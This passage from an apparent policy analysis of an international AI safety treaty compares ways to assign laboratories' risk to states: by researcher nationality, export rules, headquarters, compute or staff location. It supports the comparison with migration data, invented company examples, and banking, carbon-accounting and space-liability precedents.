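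A training weight would also give the laboratory's own state a bad incentive. Because the weights must add up to one, any risk assigned to the United States lowers China's total. China could then reduce its duties by paying its researchers to spend a year abroad, without making any model safer or giving up any power over the laboratory.

Given these incentives, it is better to give training no weight when assigning risk, at least until someone can measure its effect well enough to defend a number. If a government ran a course for the staff of one particular foreign laboratory, a treaty could require it to report the course to the other parties without assigning it any of the laboratory's risk. This would apply even though an exception might seem reasonable, because the government would know who was coming and could cancel the course.

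## Researchers who change countries, and the US deemed export rule

Giving no weight to training doesn't settle how a treaty should count the researchers themselves. Many work outside the country where they were born, and some later move again, taking their knowledge with them. US export law already assigns people to countries to determine when telling a foreign colleague something counts as exporting it.

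### How many stay

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, began with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were at American institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

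If the 100 were a random sample, the true share moving to Chinese institutions could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. The ten were also unusually influential. Two, including Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

An older measure based on citizenship gives a similar result. *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates through 2018 stayed in the US for at least five years. Neither study uses birthplace. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree in Toronto would count as Chinese for CSET but not for Sheehan and Zhuang. Conference authors are also a poor guide to the staff of AI companies, since 40 of the 87 who stayed are professors. The follow-up therefore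 cannot give the share of foreign-born researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The share of researchers who stay can be high even while fewer arrive. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, studied NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022 for its Global AI Talent Tracker, using the country of their first degree as a rough proxy for origin. Most of the figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the 38% comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

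| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly 50% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| At American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| First degree from China, among those at American institutions | 27% | 38% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives Chinese-educated researchers in the United States as a share of all authors, which was $0.59 \times 0.27 \approx 0.16$ in 2019 and $0.42 \times 0.38 \approx 0.16$ in 2022. American institutions therefore depended more on Chinese-educated researchers in 2022, but only because their other researchers had become a smaller part of the field. Of all Chinese-educated authors, 56% were in the United States in 2019 and about a third in 2022. The number of Chinese-educated authors grew quickly, mostly outside the United States.

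This reversed an older pattern. MacroPolo (2019), the Paulson Institute's research group, estimated that about three-quarters of the China-educated authors from the previous decade worked outside China. The 2022 figures are now old too, and Sheehan and Zhuang finished their follow-up before both governments tightened their rules in 2026.

### What moved with Wu Yonghui

Wu Yonghui, the Gemini researcher who joined ByteDance, had been a vice president at Google, according to Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*. When he arrived in early 2025, ByteDance put him in charge of infrastructure and algorithm design for its large models. Several team leaders who had reported to the head of its Seed team began reporting to him instead, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025).

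Wu may not have changed countries at all. DevX reported that he would work from California, and Tech Buzz China's *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026) lists San Jose in his profile. If so, the location test for staff would still assign his work to the United States, although his employer is now controlled from China. Sheehan and Zhuang's method would count him as having left, because it classifies researchers by institution, not home address.

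At least one former Google colleague made the same move. Qiao Siyuan studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, earned a doctorate at Johns Hopkins and worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind. He joined ByteDance after Wu did but had left for Meta by November 2025, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang Lu, who had led a project at Google, joined ByteDance in 2024 to lead research on video generation and then went to Apple. Researchers can therefore also take knowledge back to American companies.

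None of these reports alleges that anyone took code or documents. But a researcher who helped develop Gemini would remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and much of that is unpublished. Google would still have this knowledge after the researcher left, but it would lose the researcher's labour and judgement.

### How the deemed export rule works

A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (Gamalski 2025, *Understanding U.S. Deemed Export Rules*). BIS treats it as an export to that person's home country, even if the information never leaves the United States.

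An employer first has to find out whether the information is subject to export controls. Published information is not, and neither are the results of basic research that the researchers intend to publish. For anything else, a release happens when someone shares the technology with a foreign person in speech or writing, or lets that person inspect something in a way that reveals it. Walking past a machine is not a release unless the machine's appearance reveals the technology.

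The employer then has to check the recipient's status. American citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees and people granted asylum are not foreign persons under the rule. The rule assigns everyone else to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so birthplace does not matter and a dual citizen has only one country for this purpose. The State Department has separate, stricter rules for military technology, under which every citizenship a person holds or has held counts.

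Finally, the employer needs a licence if sending the same information to that country would require one, unless an exemption applies. The next table uses the rules for gate-all-around transistors, a design for the most advanced chips, as they stood in June 2026. It assumes the employer hired each person that year to work in California.

| Person | Country under the rule | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
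| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | Yes |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada | Canada | No |
| British citizen who later became a permanent resident of China | China | Yes |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | None | No |

### Which AI knowledge it covers

The June text of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, part of the official online code of federal regulations, exempted deemed exports from the special licence requirements for advanced AI chips and the technology behind them. A company could therefore discuss the design of an AI chip with a Chinese engineer in California without the licence it would need to send the drawings to China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that the November rule on remote access amended this section, so the exemption may have changed since.

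Holland & Knight note that the November rule also formally removed the control on model weights that BIS had abandoned in 2025. That control had exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in certain countries, so the employer's nationality mattered more than the employee's. No standing control now specifically covers model weights, and the old one never covered the general skill of training a model. Most of what someone like Wu knows about language models therefore seems to fall outside the deemed export rule, though trade-secret law and his contract with Google could still restrict what he shares.

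The Commerce Department can also impose controls on one company by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A second letter two weeks later exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 but mentioned no exemption for Fable 5. The department lifted its controls on Fable soon afterwards.

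Mondaq's analysis calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The first letter was unpublished, and The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. The department relied on legal powers other than the control on weights, so removing that control does not stop it from sending a similar letter.

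Even without a letter, a model's answers can contain controlled technology. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of a foreign employee who receives controlled information while testing an unreleased model for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. It recommends that the government publish criteria for vetting people in such jobs instead of excluding them by nationality. That seems better because a company can apply published criteria before it hires someone, whereas Anthropic had to cut off staff it already employed.

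One clear advantage of using the deemed export rule to count people is that it gives nearly everyone a single country. But the rule assumes that knowledge given to a Chinese citizen has gone to China, and only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers went to Chinese institutions. Export officials can reasonably worry about one in ten, since a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but a risk metric that assigned all 100 to China would be wrong about most of them.

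### China's limits on travel

Unlike the American rule, which limits what foreign researchers may learn, China's controls limit its own researchers' travel. In 2025 Chinese officials warned AI leaders to avoid the United States but did not formally ban travel there, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carries a May 2026 Bloomberg report that some founders, researchers and executives now need official approval to travel abroad. Officials were selecting people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that some companies were also asking senior researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

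By late September, the approval requirement also applied to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to Bloomberg's sources in *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times). The sources in these reports are unnamed, and the number of researchers affected is unknown.

Under other published restrictions, China has been able since 15 September to impose exit bans on people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Pandey's *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* reports that breaching China's technology export rules can also lead to a ban. Investment rules in force since July restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies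 Need an AI Talent Strategy*. These rules come closest to the deemed export rule, because they treat moving a person as a way of exporting technology.

Travel limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit people who already have important jobs in China. They might also lead younger engineers to leave before officials consider them important, a possibility raised in the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Unlike the exit bans on Manus's founders, the approval system affects people who are not accused of breaking any rule.

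### Four ways to count one researcher

Suppose a researcher was born in China, earned her doctorate in the United States and works for a laboratory in London. The laboratory has a risk of 10 units and 100 researchers who contribute equally to it, so her share is 0.1 units.

| Rule | State assigned her 0.1 units | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | China | Nothing |
| Citizenship | China, or Britain if she has naturalised | A new citizenship |
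| Place of training | United States by doctorate; possibly China by first degree | Further study |
| Present workplace | Britain | A new job or a transfer |

A researcher's birthplace is easy to record, but it doesn't affect what anyone can now do about the laboratory. If American laboratories had 100 units of risk and their researchers matched the 2022 sample, China would be assigned 38 units, using the country of first degree as a stand-in for birthplace, though its inspectors could not enter the laboratories. The United States could lower its total by replacing American-born staff with foreign-born staff. China could lower its total only by keeping people from leaving or persuading them to quit, so its travel limits would become a way to reduce its treaty duties.

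A test based on birthplace would also treat naturalised citizens as foreign for life. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. A treaty that required laboratories to report where their staff were born would give officials another list that they could misuse.

Counting researchers by citizenship at least lets them change which state they count towards, and the deemed export rule shows how to avoid counting dual citizens twice. But each naturalisation would add to the host state's total, giving it a reason to refuse citizenship to the researchers it most wants to keep. Because a state would have duties for its citizens' work, it might also demand information from them about laboratories abroad, which would give employers a reason not to hire them. Counting researchers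 by where they trained would let a state reduce its total by refusing student visas, the problem already described for DeepSeek.

Of the four options, assigning researchers by their present workplace is best for a treaty meant to reduce risk. British officials can interview the researcher in London and inspect her office whatever her nationality, and Britain gains nothing by preferring one nationality to another. The rule could still encourage a company to move its staff to a state with lighter duties. It also works badly for someone like Wu, because American officials can question him in San Jose but cannot direct ByteDance. As with Google DeepMind, the treaty could assign the risk by control and use staff locations only to decide which state inspects.

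### When a move changes the risk

Counting people by workplace can make a move look as if it only transfers risk from one state to another. Let $a$ be what a researcher contributed to the old laboratory's risk, $r$ what a replacement contributes there, $b$ what the researcher adds at the new laboratory, and $m$ what the new colleagues add by using methods they learn from the researcher. The change in global risk is

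$$\Delta R = (r - a) + (b + m).$$

The first bracket is the change for the old laboratory's state and the second is the change for the new one's. With invented numbers for a senior researcher who contributed 0.4 units before moving, the results could be:

| Case | Old state | New state | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement and no new methods; adds 0.3 at the new laboratory | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
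| Replacement adds 0.3; researcher adds 0.3 and new methods add 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The second case is more worrying and probably more typical of senior moves between well-funded companies, which still have their methods after someone leaves and can usually hire a replacement. A safety researcher's move might have the opposite effect, because $a$ would be negative if her work had been reducing the old laboratory's risk.

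A metric that moved a fixed 0.4 units with the researcher would miss all of these effects, because it would always leave the global total unchanged. It would be more accurate to remeasure each laboratory's risk after an important move, without estimating how much of it moved with one person.

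## The tests compared: one set of companies, six national totals

Counting researchers by workplace is one version of the location test, and other tests would give states quite different totals. Applying every test to the same companies shows how much the totals differ. The five companies below are invented and together have 100 units of risk.

| Company | Risk | Incorporation | Ultimate parent's headquarters | Voting control | Shares | Compute | Staff |
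|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | UK | US | US | US | 80% US, 20% UK | 60% UK, 40% US |
| B | 25 | Cayman Islands | China | China | 60% US, 40% China | 60% China, 40% Malaysia | 80% China, 20% US |
| C | 30 | US | US | US | US | US | US |
| D | 5 | Singapore | US | US | US | US | Singapore |
| E | 10 | China | China | China | China | China | China |

A resembles Google DeepMind, B resembles ByteDance, and D resembles Manus during the months when Meta owned it. The example treats the American parents of A and D as wholly American-owned, which avoids having to trace their shareholders. It also assumes that every chip and every employee contributes equally to a company's risk, which would rarely be true.

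### Six totals from the same 100 units

A state's total is the sum of each company's risk multiplied by that state's weight. Under the compute test, for example, the American total is

$$0.8 \times 30 + 0 \times 25 + 1 \times 30 + 1 \times 5 + 0 \times 10 = 59.$$

The last column of the next table shows how many units each test assigns to a state other than the one where the company's controller is.

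| Test | US | China | UK | Cayman Islands | Malaysia | Singapore | Units outside the controller's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | 30 | 10 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voting control | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional shares | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Compute | 59 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
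| Staff | 47 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 28 |

C and E each keep the same country under every test, so the United States always has at least 30 units and China at least 10. The tests differ only in how they assign the 60 units that belong to A, B and D.

Switching from the incorporation test to the headquarters test assigns all three companies to different states. A's 30 units go from Britain to the United States, B's 25 go from the Cayman Islands to China, and D's 5 go from Singapore to the United States. The voting control test gives the same totals as the headquarters test, but only because no company in this set has its headquarters in one state and a controller from another. If B moved its head office and top managers to Singapore and its founder kept his votes and his Chinese nationality, the headquarters test would assign B to Singapore, but the control test would still assign it to China.

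The proportional-share and voting-control totals differ only because of company B. Americans own 60% of it, so proportional shares assign 15 of its 25 units to the United States instead of China, even though the US government cannot direct the company. A majority threshold that added all American holdings together would assign the other 10 units to the United States too, giving it 90 and China 10.

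The compute test assigns 6 of A's units to Britain and 10 of B's to Malaysia because the companies have computers there. The staff test increases Britain's total to 18 because most of A's researchers work there. It also assigns 5 of B's units to the United States and moves D's 5 from the United States to Singapore. Those two changes cancel out in the American total, which falls from 59 to 47 entirely because of A. National totals can therefore hide changes that matter to inspectors, who visit companies.

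If the treaty counted the Cayman Islands, a British territory, towards Britain, the incorporation test would give Britain 55 units, more than the United States and China combined. Britain could inspect A's computers and staff, but probably nothing of B's except its registration.

If each state could choose whichever test in the table gave it the lowest total, the United States and China would choose incorporation and record 30 and 10 units respectively. Every other state could choose headquarters and record none. The sum would be 40, and A, B and D would not be counted. If each state were instead assigned its highest total, the sum would be 185.

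The choice of test also affects how many states have to join the treaty. Two members would cover all 100 units under the headquarters test, whereas the compute test would miss 10 units if Malaysia stayed out. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, has found something similar with its banking statistics. Fewer countries report the figures that group a bank's offices worldwide under its parent, but coverage is not necessarily worse, because each country also reports its own banks' foreign offices. The drawback of the headquarters test for an AI treaty is that losing one large member would reduce coverage more. Without China, it would miss 35 units, compared with 25 under the compute test.

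### One test with tie-breakers

The simplest design applies one test to every company and uses other tests only when the first gives no clear answer. Carbon accounting shows what can go wrong without a common test. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards for reporting emissions, each company can choose to count either emissions in proportion to its ownership stake in each operation or all the emissions of operations it controls. A company that chooses the second option counts none of the emissions from operations it partly owns but does not control.

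Suppose two companies have a joint venture that emits 10 units. The first owns 60% and controls it, and the second owns 40%. The rules let each company report emissions either by control or by ownership share. If the first company reports by control and the second by share, they report $10 + 4 = 14$ units in total. If they swap methods, they report $6 + 0 = 6$.

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) proposes to drop the proportional option. In 2023, only 2% of the companies that published emissions through the disclosure organisation CDP used it. The revised standard would recommend financial control, the power to direct an operation's financial and operating policies in order to benefit from it. Companies could still choose operational control, the authority to set how the operation runs, so the standard would still allow more than one test. According to Terrascope, a carbon-accounting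 company, the public draft is due in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard at the end of 2028, and the existing rules apply until then.

The Bank for International Settlements has a stricter procedure for deciding a bank's nationality. Its 2019 guidelines assign a bank to the country where its controlling parent is incorporated. The controlling parent is the highest company in the group that regulators supervise on a consolidated basis, meaning that they supervise the group as a whole. If the top company is an unsupervised shell or a car maker, officials go down the chain of ownership until they reach a company that regulators do supervise. If there is none, the bank counts as its own parent.

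This procedure could skip B's Cayman company and stop at a supervised company in Beijing. Adding another shell at the top would not change the result. But the procedure depends on regulators already supervising the whole group, as they do for banks. If the American government chose not to supervise A's parent, officials would move down the ownership chain to A and count it as British. An AI treaty that copied the rule would give governments an incentive not to supervise their companies.

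A safer test would start with the state where the people who approve the ultimate parent's major training runs normally work. If they work in several states, the treaty could use voting control, or the state with the most staff if nobody has control. If states were still tied, splitting the risk equally between them would guarantee an answer. The Bank does not need this last step because it can put a bank with no single controlling parent in a separate category of "consortium banks". A treaty that did the same would assign those companies' risk to no state.

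These rules produce the headquarters totals of 65 and 35 for the five companies. They count all of the risk exactly once and assign it to states that can question the people in charge. Most companies would be easy to classify. For difficult ones, a treaty secretariat could copy the Bank, which records the nationality of every reporting bank and uses this information to help national authorities settle disagreements.

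Its main weakness is that one decision can move a company's entire risk to another state. If B's owners made a Singapore company its parent and rented a nominal head office there, a test based on the registered address would move all 25 units to Singapore, while a test based on where the decision-makers work would move none. If the decision-makers moved there too, the second test would also assign all 25 units to Singapore, even if most of B's computers and staff stayed in China.

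### Fixed fractions

A treaty could soften that effect by giving each test a fixed fraction of every company's risk. Let $\alpha_k$ be the fraction for test $k$, and $w_{c,s}^{(k)}$ the weight which that test gives to company $c$ in state $s$. The combined weight is

$$w_{c,s} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, w_{c,s}^{(k)}.$$

If the fractions add up to one and each test's weights add up to one, the combined weights do too. The design is therefore complete and free of double counting, as long as officials have all the data.

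The next table combines headquarters, compute and staff, with two different sets of fractions.

| Headquarters / compute / staff | US | China | UK | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 59 | 31.25 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 20% / 40% / 40% | 55.4 | 29 | 9.6 | 4 | 2 |

The American and Chinese totals hardly change between the two rows, but Britain's, Malaysia's and Singapore's each increase by 60%. No obvious evidence could show which row is right. Governments would probably bargain over the fractions, and countries with few AI companies would have the most to gain or lose relative to their totals.

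Fixed fractions limit how much a company can gain by moving only on paper. Under the first set of fractions, a nominal head office in Singapore would move at most 12.5 of B's units. But mixing several tests gives companies more figures to manipulate, all of which officials have to check. Companies would have to disclose where their computers and staff are, which Google does not do for its laboratory.

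Rented computers are a particular problem. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a similar concern in carbon accounting, that a company could report lower direct emissions by leasing equipment instead of owning it, even though the emissions stayed the same. The working group was considering whether to count leased equipment only if it appears on the user's balance sheet, but some members worried that this would leave out short leases. In a poll of 42 members, 13 supported the balance-sheet rule, 9 preferred to count whatever the company has the right to use, 12 wanted the answer to depend on which control test a company had chosen, and 8 abstained.

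An AI treaty should count the computers a company has the right to use, whether it owns or rents them. If the treaty counted only computers that a company owned, B could sell its Malaysian data centre, rent it back and remove 10 units from the compute test while still using the same chips. A rule based on companies' balance sheets would include some rented computers, but a lease for a training run of a few months might fall under the exception for short leases.

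Fractions are also a clumsy way to distribute the power to intervene. The first set of fractions assigns Malaysia 2.5 units, but its officials cannot use that figure to decide what to do, because they cannot stop a tenth of B's training run. They can only suspend the run on their territory or leave it alone, so Malaysia's duty is better defined as a specific task than as a percentage.

### The state best able to stop the activity

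A third design assigns each company to whichever state could most effectively stop its dangerous work. In this example, that would probably be the United States for A, C and D, and China for B and E. These assignments give the same totals as the headquarters test, but officials reach them differently. For A, they would compare American power over the parent and 80% of the computers with British power over 60% of the staff.

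This is the most direct way to match risk with power, and a shell company would not change the result. It is also the hardest design to verify, because outsiders may not learn which government can stop a company until a government tries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that the host state, the operator's home state and the users' state may all claim authority over the same data centre. Whether a claim gives a government control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

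The answer could also differ between a company's activities. If B carried out one large training run entirely in Malaysia, Malaysia could cut the power quickly, while China could order B's managers not to start again elsewhere. A treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to assign whole companies or individual runs to states. If they assigned runs, a company's risk could move between states several times a year.

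Governments would also have an incentive to give up powers that the treaty depends on, because doing so could reduce their totals. Suppose the United States repealed the emergency powers it might use against A's parent, and Britain passed a law allowing inspectors to halt work in London. A tribunal might then decide that Britain was best able to stop A, and 30 units would move from the American total to the British one although nothing about A had changed. The drafters could reduce this problem by requiring every state to adopt the same minimum powers and comparing only how much of the company each state could reach with them. In practice, that would be close to a headquarters or location test.

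### Overlapping duties

The last design gives duties to every state with a relevant link to a company. Global banks already work under such a system. Avdjiev, Hardy and colleagues explain in *Home and host country prudential regulation and spillovers in dollar credit* that these banks face rules from both the country where they operate and the country of their headquarters.

Duties that overlap between states are a poor basis for measuring each state's share. If every state counted in full any company with a registration, head office, computers or staff on its territory, the United States would count A, B, C and D, or 90 units. China would count 35, Britain 30, the Cayman Islands and Malaysia 25 each, and Singapore 5, for a total of 210. China would still count 35 units, but its share would fall from 35% under the headquarters test to about 17%, because more than one state would count each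 of A, B and D.

The best precedent for sharing a duty without inflating the total is the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972). It defines a launching state as one that launches an object or procures its launch, or one whose territory or facility is used. States that launch an object together are jointly and severally liable for the damage it causes, so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The state that pays can then seek contributions from the others, and the participants can agree beforehand how to divide the cost.

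Suppose a satellite launched by two states causes $100 million of damage, and the two had agreed to split the cost 70/30. The victim's state could recover the full $100 million from the state with the 30% share, which could then claim $70 million from its partner. Each state is liable for the full amount, but the victim's state can recover only $100 million in total, and the two final shares add up to 100%. If instead two states' space objects collide and harm a third state, the two divide the burden according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how much each was at fault.

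B's training of its model in Malaysia would be the AI equivalent of a launch from foreign territory. Under a rule like the Convention's, anyone harmed by the model could claim full compensation from either China or Malaysia. Malaysia might find this unfair, since it could have to pay for decisions made in Beijing. It could require a promise of reimbursement before letting the data centre open, but a small host would have trouble collecting if a much larger state refused to pay.

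The precedent has a more basic limit, because liability concerns payment after damage, and most of an AI treaty's duties would apply before any damage occurred. Space law deals with prevention mainly in another treaty, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and supervise private space activities. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* says it is unclear how that treaty's rules on responsibility relate to its rules on liability, although the 1972 Convention later clarified some of this. An AI treaty should specify how its risk shares, supervision duties and any liability for damage are connected.

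Overlapping duties are a good way to organise supervision on most criteria. Each state reports what it can see, and if one inspectorate fails, another may notice the problem. A company gains little by restructuring on paper, because giving B a new parent in Singapore would add duties for Singapore without removing those of China or Malaysia. However, states might rely on each other to act, so the treaty would have to give each one specific tasks and make clear that another state's failure does not excuse its own.

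| Design | Completeness | Double counting | Power to intervene | Verifiability | Resistance to paper restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test with tie-breakers | Full, if the last tie-breaker always gives an answer | None | Strong for headquarters or control, weak for incorporation | Good, except when control is disputed | Good, if the test follows where decision-makers work |
| Fixed fractions | Full, if all the data exist | None | Weak, because shares do not match tasks | Poor, because officials must check several tests | Moderate, because one change moves only part of the risk |
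| State best able to stop the activity | Full, once someone decides each case | None | Strongest in principle | Poor, because powers are often untested | Strong against companies, weak against governments that give up powers |
| Overlapping duties | Full, if every company has at least one supervisor | Unavoidable if used as risk shares | Strong, because each state uses the powers it has | Good for local facts | Strong, because new links do not cancel old ones |

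### Shares that add up and duties that overlap

A treaty could assign each company's risk by one test and still give several states duties to supervise it, as in the arrangement for Google DeepMind. Let $w_{c,s}$ be state $s$'s share of company $c$'s risk, as before, and let $d_{c,s}$ be 1 if that state has a duty to supervise the company and 0 if it does not. The two sets of numbers follow different rules:

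$$\sum_s w_{c,s} = 1, \qquad \sum_s d_{c,s} \ge 1.$$

For A, the United States would have a share of 1 and Britain a share of 0, but both would have a duty of 1. Britain's supervision would add nothing to the global total.

Both accounting precedents keep separate records in a similar way. The Bank for International Settlements publishes banking data by residence, which counts activity where it takes place, and by nationality, which counts it towards the country where the group has its headquarters. Its explanatory note *Residence and nationality in international financial statistics* (2024) concludes that both views have merit and that the right choice depends on the question. Residence data show how money relates to activity in a country, while nationality data show who makes the decisions.

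Totals by residence and by nationality can differ greatly. The Bank for International Settlements (2026) estimates that companies' affiliates outside their home countries had issued almost $11 trillion of the $33 trillion in international bonds outstanding in September 2025. For example, the Brazilian mining company Vale borrows through a Cayman company. The debt belongs to the Cayman Islands by residence and to Brazil by nationality. If Vale lends the money on to its Brazilian office, residence statistics record a second debt there. Statistics that group a bank's worldwide business avoid this double counting by leaving out dealings between its offices. An AI treaty would need the same rule for D, whose Singapore staff use their American parent's computers. Otherwise, Singapore might report D's 5 units while the United States also counted them in the parent's total.

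The GHG Protocol's proposed revision would also keep some emissions outside a company's main total. A company that runs an operation without financially controlling it would report those emissions separately if leaving them out would give an incomplete picture. A risk metric could likewise give Britain a total of 0 and list separately the 30 units that Britain helps to supervise.

States can also use the two records to divide work and costs. Suppose the treaty requires one inspection for each unit of risk, with half at data centres and half at offices. Data-centre inspections are divided between countries in proportion to each company's computers there, and office inspections in proportion to its staff. A would need 15 data-centre inspections, 12 in the United States and 3 in Britain, and 15 office inspections, 6 in the United States and 9 in Britain. British officials would therefore carry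 out 12 of A's 30 inspections. The United States would pay for all 30, because A's risk counts towards the US total.

| State | Risk assigned, and inspections paid for | Inspections carried out |
|---|---|---|
| US | 65 | 53 |
| China | 35 | 27.5 |
| UK | 0 | 12 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 5 |
| Singapore | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The half inspections are averages, since officials could do five in two years. The United States would pay for 14.5 inspections abroad, 12 of A in Britain and 2.5 of D in Singapore. China would pay for 5 in Malaysia and for 2.5 inspections of B that the United States would carry out. The Cayman Islands do not appear because B has nothing there to inspect, but Britain would have to ensure that the islands' authorities kept accurate records of B's owners.

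Reimbursement answers part of the objection that Britain or Malaysia would be working for another state's benefit. It also gives the paying state a reason to check that the inspections are useful. But while inspectors can divide their visits, a state cannot meet its duty to act on their findings by doing 40% or 60% of the job. If British officials found that A was about to begin a dangerous training run, they would have to tell the Americans and stop whatever part of the work was in Britain. The United States would have to order the parent to stop the rest.

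The arrangement depends on states trusting each other's inspectors, which would be hardest in B's case. American officials would be inspecting a Chinese company's office at China's expense, and China might suspect them of collecting trade secrets. Joint inspections could help, and so could a rule limiting what inspectors may copy or pass on. If China still refused to pay, the American duty to inspect would have to continue while the treaty's dispute procedure dealt with the bill. Otherwise China could end foreign inspections of B by withholding the money.
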